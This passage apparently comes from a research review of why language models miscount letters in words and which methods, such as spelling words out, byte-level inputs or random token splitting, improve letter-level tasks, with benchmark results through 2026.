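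In *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, Fu, Ferrando and colleagues asked eight models to list the letters in each of 10,000 words and how many times each letter appears. The instructions included "strawberry", with its three r's, as a worked example. GPT-4o made at least one mistake in 17 percent of the words, and models with 7 to 11 billion parameters did so in 63 to 74 percent.

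The models seldom listed a letter that wasn't in the word, and they usually got the count right for letters that occur once. Most errors concerned letters that occur two or more times, and there the models tended to give too low a number. The correlations with errors show how much repetition matters:

| Property of the word | Correlation with errors, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Frequency in text | −0.05 to 0.02 |
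| Number of tokens | 0.14 to 0.30 |
| Number of letters | 0.40 to 0.59 |
| Number of letters minus number of different letters | 0.45 to 0.72 |

Fu and colleagues found that models miscount a letter about as often when it appears twice in one token as when it appears once in each of two tokens. If models registered that "berry" contains an r but not that it contains two, the first case should cause more errors. The similar error rates suggest that the models fail at adding up the letters, or fall back on a default of 1.

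The paper also concludes that tokenization isn't the fundamental issue. But the letters are hidden from the models in both cases, so the comparison can't show how well the models would count letters they could see.

Defaulting to a count of 1 would explain why the models undercount repeated letters, but it probably isn't the whole explanation for larger models. If they all did this, they would tend to fail on the same words, but in CharBench, the counting errors of different models hardly overlapped.

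### Miscounting words that are in plain view

Models can miscount even when they don't need to recover any letters. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five small models how many times "apple" occurs in a list that repeats it ten times, where each "apple" is one token. The 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 answered 8, the 3-billion-parameter version answered 14, and the smallest Qwen2.5 answered 8. Only the two larger Qwen models were right. Putting commas between the words corrected two of the three models that had failed.

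When a banana replaced one apple in the middle of the list, all five models gave a wrong number. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen still answered 10, the length of the list, so its earlier success may have come from measuring the list instead of counting apples. It answered 0 for a list of bananas, so the words had some effect on its answer.

Like Datta and colleagues, Venkatesh argues that the models have the right count and then overwrite it. A linear probe predicted the number of apples in the prompt with an R² above 0.99 for most layers of both Llama models. But each extra apple also makes the prompt one token longer, so the probe may have been detecting the prompt's length.

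The experiment found an MLP that helps produce the wrong answer. In the smallest Llama, the MLP in layer 14 changes the leading number from 12 to 8, and switching it off changed the model's answer. But the right answer was 10, so the MLP replaced one wrong number with another, which one wouldn't expect if it were overriding a correct count.

*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) attributes counting errors to the last step, where the model turns a total into a digit. In most of the experiments, the model counts the animals or objects mentioned in a passage, and in some it counts letters. The directions that encode the count are almost perpendicular to the digits' rows in the unembedding matrix, with cosine similarities of at most 0.032. Unrelated vectors would be about as close to perpendicular, since two random vectors with 4,096 entries typically have a similarity of about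 0.016.

This mismatch doesn't seem to be the only problem. In Qwen3 8B, adjusting the rows for the digits 1 to 9 raised accuracy from 13.7 to 60.7 percent when the model had to choose among those digits, but accuracy was zero when it could write anything. Retraining part of the attention mechanism instead brought accuracy to 83.1 percent when the model could write anything. So a good part of the fault seems to lie earlier, in how attention moves the count to the position where the model answers. Garcia's main probes read the count at the positions of the counted items rather than at the answer position.

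### Is one forward pass enough?

The four steps fit Watkins and Bloom's suggestion that GPT-J needs several passes to work out which letters a word contains, but a single pass is sometimes enough. GPT-4o scored 89.5 percent in CharBench when answering with only a number, and the byte models almost always identified correctly whether a word contains a given letter.

Xu and Ma discuss a theoretical limit on how many different letters a model can count in one pass, which depends on the size of its vectors. English has 26 letters and current models use vectors with thousands of entries, so this limit is unlikely to matter for single words. Fu and colleagues also note that many current models have larger vectors than the limit requires.

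A model can also add within a single pass. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds up the lengths of tokens within two layers, though only approximately. But that skill helps predict every line break in text with a fixed line width, while knowing how many r's a word has rarely helps predict ordinary text. Xu and Ma list this lack of letter-level training as a separate explanation. It could explain why a model that has all the information it needs never learned to combine it, and would also explain why such a model falls back on the most common answer.

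### An experiment to separate the explanations

One could test a model on counting letters in the same words written two ways, normally and with spaces between the letters so that each letter is its own token. The model would have to answer every question with a single digit, and each correct digit would appear equally often. The difference in accuracy would show how much it matters that ordinary tokens hide the letters.

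To test for a default answer, one could correct the scores for it. If s(c) is the score that the model gives to digit c for one prompt, and s̄(c) is its average score for that digit over many other prompts, the corrected score is

s′(c) = s(c) − s̄(c).

A model that always answers 1 may still give "3" a slightly higher score than usual when the word has three r's. The corrected scores would reveal this, and Datta and colleagues' 10,000 prompts would be enough to try it on ordinary tokens. The explanations predict different results:

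| Main cause of miscounting | Ordinary tokens, corrected scores | Spaced letters, original scores | Spaced letters, corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden letters | Low accuracy | High | High |
| Failure to select or add up in one pass | Low | Low | Low |
| A default that outweighs the right count | High | Low | High |

These causes may well occur together in real models. The correction removes only a preference that is the same for every prompt. Correcting a default that varies with the word or the question would require intervening inside the model.

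One could train a single probe for the requested count on 20 letters and check whether it also works for the other six. If it does, one could then push the model's vectors along the probe's direction and see whether its answer changes to match. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) pushed the vectors of a model that counts objects in images along its count direction, and the model's accuracy rose by about 6 to 8 points on some sets of images.

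The effect of an intervention would depend on the layer. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), the running count of items was readable at every depth, but only changes made in the middle layers altered the answer. A test confined to the last layers, where Datta and colleagues looked for suppression, could therefore miss a count that the model uses.

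## What makes models better at letter-level tasks?

Researchers have tried to improve models' letter skills by having them write out the letters before answering, adding spelling to the embeddings, changing the tokens, and training on letter tasks. Each method gives the model something different, so its gains are evidence about what the model lacked. Writing out the letters needs no retraining and brings some of the largest gains.

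### Writing the letters down first

A model that first writes "s t r a w b e r r y" doesn't have to do the whole count in one forward pass. Each letter becomes a separate token, and later passes receive all ten as input. The model still has to recover the letters, but it can do so one at a time, which is what it does best. It can also spread the addition over several passes by keeping a running total:

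s, t, r (1), a, w, b, e, r (2), r (3), y.

Each step then requires only the next letter, a comparison with r and the previous total.

Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Character-Level Manipulation via Divide and Conquer*, applied this idea to editing. To insert an a after every e in "hello", the model first writes "h e l l o", then edits the list to "h e a l l o", and finally joins the letters into "heallo". They tested four models on the 1,000 most frequent English words and compared the method with prompts that had one or four worked examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with the best of those other prompts, followed by the percentage with the three-stage method:

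| Model | Delete a letter | Insert a letter | Substitute a letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 90 → 95 | 16 → 90 | 66 → 94 |
| GPT-4o mini | 88 → 92 | 46 → 81 | 79 → 92 |
| Llama 3 8B | 57 → 72 | 12 → 64 | 33 → 73 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58 → 77 | 11 → 51 | 44 → 69 |

When the prompt told GPT-3.5 to show its reasoning step by step, it got only 5 percent of insertions right, compared with 16 percent after a single worked example. Separating the letters helps, but writing more text is not enough by itself. In another test, the researchers put spaces between the letters in the prompt, so the model didn't have to write anything first. The probability of the correct first token of the answer rose by a median of 143 percent across 1,000 words.

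Accuracy was 99.3 percent for splitting the word, 89.6 percent for editing the letters and 63.6 percent for joining them. When joining, models sometimes "corrected" the result, writing "include" instead of "iclude" after removing the n. They also tended to stop after the first match, so replacing a with x turned "data" into "dxta" instead of "dxtx". Counting doesn't require joining the letters, so it avoids the first error but not the second.

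Models also have to list the letters before they answer. When Xiong and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B whether "hello" contains an "a", it said yes and then went through the word letter by letter. It correctly rejected all five letters, but still concluded that the fifth was an "a". Its initial "yes" was part of the input for everything it wrote afterwards, though Xiong and colleagues present this as correct reasoning with a wrong conclusion.

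### Models trained to reason at length

Reasoning models learn to write out a long solution before they answer, so they can spell a word without a special prompt. Larni and colleagues compared open models that reason this way with open models that don't. For English words of six or more tokens, the reasoning models gave the right length 75 percent of the time and the others 46 percent. Because the two groups contained different models, reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

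Comparisons within a single model show smaller and less consistent effects of reasoning. With four worked examples in the prompt, reasoning raised Qwen3.6 27B's accuracy on the length of English words from 96.5 to 100 percent. But its accuracy at recognising palindromes, strings that read the same in both directions, fell from 95.2 to 88.6 percent. Larni and colleagues suggest that reasoning interferes with tasks the model can already do.

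Their own results suggest another explanation, because reasoning raised palindrome accuracy from 91.9 to 95.5 percent when there were no worked examples. The worked examples showed only a bare answer to each question, which may have led the model to check the letters less carefully. Gemma 4 31B had the same scores with and without reasoning on four of the six tasks, so the reasoning setting may hardly have changed what it did.

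Reasoning also helps models count when no letters are hidden. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) tested models on how many records in a long text belong to a given category, such as cities or flowers. Reasoning raised a Qwen model's accuracy from 32 to 96 percent and a Gemma model's from 30 to 62 percent. Writing things down also makes it easier to add up the matches, so a reasoning model's success at counting r's doesn't show that hidden letters were the only obstacle.

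### Adding spelling to the embeddings

Another approach is to put the spelling into the input vector, so that the model doesn't have to infer it. Rabe and colleagues gave each of the 256 possible bytes its own learned vector. They then combined a token's ordinary embedding with the vectors of its first 16 bytes, b₁ to b₁₆:

e(t) = ½ [e_tok(t) + (1/α)(R₁b₁ + R₂b₂ + … + R₁₆b₁₆)].

Rᵢ rotates a byte's vector by an amount that depends on its position, so "ab" and "ba" get different sums. The constant α keeps the two halves of the formula at about the same size. All tokens share the byte vectors, so what the model learns about "r" in one token carries over to other tokens that contain it. The method doesn't change the number of tokens and adds negligible computation.

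Rabe and colleagues trained models with about 40 to 800 million parameters, with and without the added spelling, on the same text in the same order. The improvement in predicting text was worth about 8 percent of the training compute. They also gave the largest models letter tasks, with three examples in each prompt:

| Task | Ordinary embeddings | With spelling added |
|---|---|---|
| Count a letter | 12.6% | 27.4% |
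| Name the letter at a given position | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Reverse the word | 0% | 0% |

Counting accuracy more than doubled but was still poor, and a model that always gave the most common number might do just as well. When asked to reverse "wheat", the models wrote "wheat". Having the letters in the input evidently isn't enough for models of this size to learn to use them well.

The 8 percent saving seems to conflict with Itzhak and Levy's earlier experiment, in which starting from embeddings that encoded spelling hardly changed how fast RoBERTa learned. One difference is that training could freely change those embeddings, while Rabe and colleagues built spelling permanently into the input.

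The results also differ less than they seem to, because both effects are small. In Rabe and colleagues' largest models, the prediction error fell by 0.015, from 2.912 to 2.897, while Itzhak and Levy's two models differed by at most 0.01 for most of their training. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different prediction tasks.

Most of the gain may come from something other than spelling. In a control experiment, Rabe and colleagues gave each token the spelling of another token chosen at random. The prediction error was 2.901, so the wrong spellings still produced 0.011 of the 0.015 improvement. Correct spelling accounts for only about a quarter of the gain, which supports Itzhak and Levy's view that it helps little in predicting ordinary text. The paper gives only the prediction error for this control, so we can't tell how much of the improvement in counting depends on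 correct spelling.

### Splitting tokens at random during training

*StochasTok* changes the training text instead of the embeddings. After normal tokenization, it picks a random token and, if possible, splits it into two shorter tokens from the same vocabulary, such as "exam" and "ple" for "example". By default it does this once for every ten tokens, so the text becomes at most 10 percent longer. Performance on standard language benchmarks doesn't suffer.

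The researchers trained 50-million-parameter models on OpenWebText, some with random splits and some without. They then fine-tuned both kinds on multiple-choice questions, such as which of four words has the most n's or ends in "ad". The models trained with random splits quickly became almost perfect, while those trained on ordinary tokens never reached high accuracy. BPE-dropout, an older method that randomly skips some of the tokenizer's merges, helped less.

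Both kinds of model received ordinary tokens during fine-tuning and testing, so the letters were equally hidden from them. The difference must come from what the models had learned about their tokens beforehand. The models trained with random splits also answered almost perfectly about strings longer than half the word containing them, even though the fine-tuning questions covered only strings up to that length.

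The method also works on a model that has already been trained. After another 7,000 steps of training on randomly split text, GPT-2 learned the letter questions far better. The same amount of extra training on ordinary tokens made no difference. These questions are easier than exact counting, though, because a model can tell which word has the most n's without knowing how many it has.

### Models that read bytes

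The most thorough solution is to replace tokens with bytes. Wang and colleagues' byte models were almost perfect at editing words after brief training, but other byte models do much worse. One reason is that many of them save computation by merging bytes into word-sized units early on and running most of their layers on those units, which hides the individual letters again.

Edman and Fraser (2026) measured the downside of this shortcut in *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*. They trained models with 24 layers and about 400 million parameters on 4 billion words, then trained them further on tasks from the CUTE benchmark, with 500 examples of each. Letter tasks made up all of the additional training in one version and 1 percent of it in the other. Speeds are relative to the pure byte model.

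| Model | Letter tasks only | Letter tasks 1% of the text | Training speed | Generation speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes in every layer | 97.5 | 55.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Byte and word layers interleaved | 91.8 | 44.3 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Word layers first, then byte layers | 92.0 | 17.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Ordinary tokens | 46.4 | 33.1 | 3.2 | 3.6 |

In both mixed designs, 18 of the 24 layers work on words. The design in the third row is the closest to current byte models such as the Byte Latent Transformer, which averaged 54.1 percent on CUTE. This design does well with intensive practice, but it does worse than the model with ordinary tokens when letter tasks are only a small part of the text. Interleaving the layers is just as fast and works much better.

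A test on smaller, 12-layer models shows that letter editing depends mainly on being able to attend to individual characters. When the ten middle layers processed words, the model scored 0 after training only on letter tasks. Letting the MLPs in those layers work on bytes raised the score to 1.4, while letting attention work on bytes raised it to 64.0. This is consistent with the benefit of writing a word out, which also gives each letter a position that attention can select.

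Models need practice at letter-level tasks as well as access to bytes. *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025) compared a byte model that merges its input into larger units with a 7.5-billion-parameter token model. The byte model was better at spelling (97.3 percent against 91.5), but it inserted letters correctly only 7.8 percent of the time, slightly less often than the token model. It was about as poor at inserting whole words into sentences (6.5 percent), so trouble following the instructions may explain both low scores.

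*Bolmo* (2025) provides results that separate the effect of practice from that of reading bytes. Bolmo is a 7-billion-parameter byte model built from Olmo 3, a token model. Its training text included about 75 million tokens of letter tasks, 0.04 percent of the total, and these tasks used none of the words in the CUTE test. The original Olmo 3 scored 56.9 on CUTE. Further training on the same text, with its tokens unchanged, raised its score to 72.9, and Bolmo scored 78.6. So practice added 16 points and switching to bytes added fewer than 6. Switching might add more in a model that kept bytes in every layer.

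On *EXECUTE*, ordinary models score nearly 100 percent in Amharic and several other languages that barely appear in their training data. Edman and Fraser suggest that this is because tokenizers typically have no merges for the Amharic script and fall back on single bytes. If so, a model can be better at editing words in a language it was barely trained on than in English, because it receives the characters directly.

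### Ordinary models given single characters

An ordinary model can also receive text as single characters without retraining, since every letter is a token in its vocabulary. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, found that some models lose little accuracy on multiple-choice questions split into single characters. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, accuracy fell from 95.6 to 93.3 percent for Qwen2.5 7B and from 96.8 to 93.3 percent for Gemma 2 9B. For the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, it fell from 88.6 to 52.8 percent.

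Yang and colleagues tested whether the models rebuild the original words internally by comparing each layer's vectors with the model's input embeddings. They counted an original token as recovered if it was among the five best matches at any position in the text. In the best layer, the models recovered between 51 and 97 percent of the tokens, depending on the model and the set of questions. Longer tokens were harder to recover, especially for Qwen, which recovered 86 percent of two-letter tokens but 39 percent of those with five or more letters.

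They then tested whether the models use these rebuilt tokens. They subtracted the token's direction in the unembedding matrix at the positions of its characters. Accuracy dropped sharply when they did this from the early layers onward, but hardly changed when they started in later layers. Blocking attention between a token's characters in the first five layers also reduced recovery of the token. So the early layers seem to combine the characters into something like the original token, which later layers use to understand the text.

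The main experiments don't test the effect of removing random directions, so some of the accuracy drop could come from general damage to the model. The recovery score also doesn't predict which model loses the least accuracy. Qwen had the lowest recovery on ARC-Easy, at 54 percent, but lost the least accuracy, while Llama recovered 70 percent and lost the most. Within the Qwen and Gemma families, however, models with stronger recovery in early layers lost less accuracy, and larger models did better on both measures.

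Word recovery explains how a model can work on separate letters without losing the word's meaning. It might also explain why models turn "iclude" back into "include". Models that tend to rebuild familiar words from letters may do so even when the task requires a misspelling. Neither study tested this connection.

### Letter tasks in late 2026

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent evidence on leading commercial models. It tested them without tools on 544 questions that are easy for people. The benchmark has no category for counting letters, and its object-counting questions use images. But 24 questions involve reordering, reversing or editing strings, as part of a larger group that also includes arithmetic, sorting and following strict formatting rules.

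The questions come in sets of four similar versions, and the main score is the probability that a model answers all four correctly four times in a row. This is demanding, since a model with 96.6 percent accuracy on every question would score only about 57. Here are some scores for the larger group, with the models set to low and high reasoning effort:

| Model | Low effort | High effort | Average reasoning tokens at low effort |
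|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 57.2 | 98.3 | 14 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.1 | 97.5 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43.9 | 85.3 | 32 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.7 | 83.3 | 125 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 95.8 | 97.5 | 787 |

(The token averages cover the whole benchmark, and companies count these tokens differently.)

Three of these models wrote almost no reasoning at low effort, and they gained the most from high effort. But Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote about 750 tokens at low effort and still gained 49 points. On the string questions alone, high effort raised the scores of 18 models by 26 points on average. Gemini 3.6 Flash could also run with no reasoning, and its score for the larger group was then 2.2, compared with 69.6 at high effort.

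The best models now handle these tasks very reliably when they reason first, but are much less consistent when they answer almost immediately. The scores probably understate how well they do on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model from the first half of 2026 had got wrong. People make such mistakes too. Three of the four people asked to list the capital letters in a sentence missed a letter or added one.

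Small models still make mistakes after writing out the steps. Kelly and colleagues found 132 failures in simple text procedures, 111 of them by the smallest models. In 42 of the 132, the model worked out the right result and then gave a different final answer.

Letter counting is less well documented. Rabe and colleagues collected counting failures in November 2025 from models that are now a year old, and nobody seems to have published systematic counting scores for the newest commercial models.

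A model that can run code doesn't need to know how its tokens are spelled. It can copy "strawberry" into a short program as ordinary tokens, and the program counts the characters. This is enough for someone who only wants the right count, though Xiong and colleagues correctly object that it doesn't change the model's understanding of its tokens. Larni and colleagues recommend code for the tasks on which their open models did worst, such as extracting the text between two character positions in a long document.
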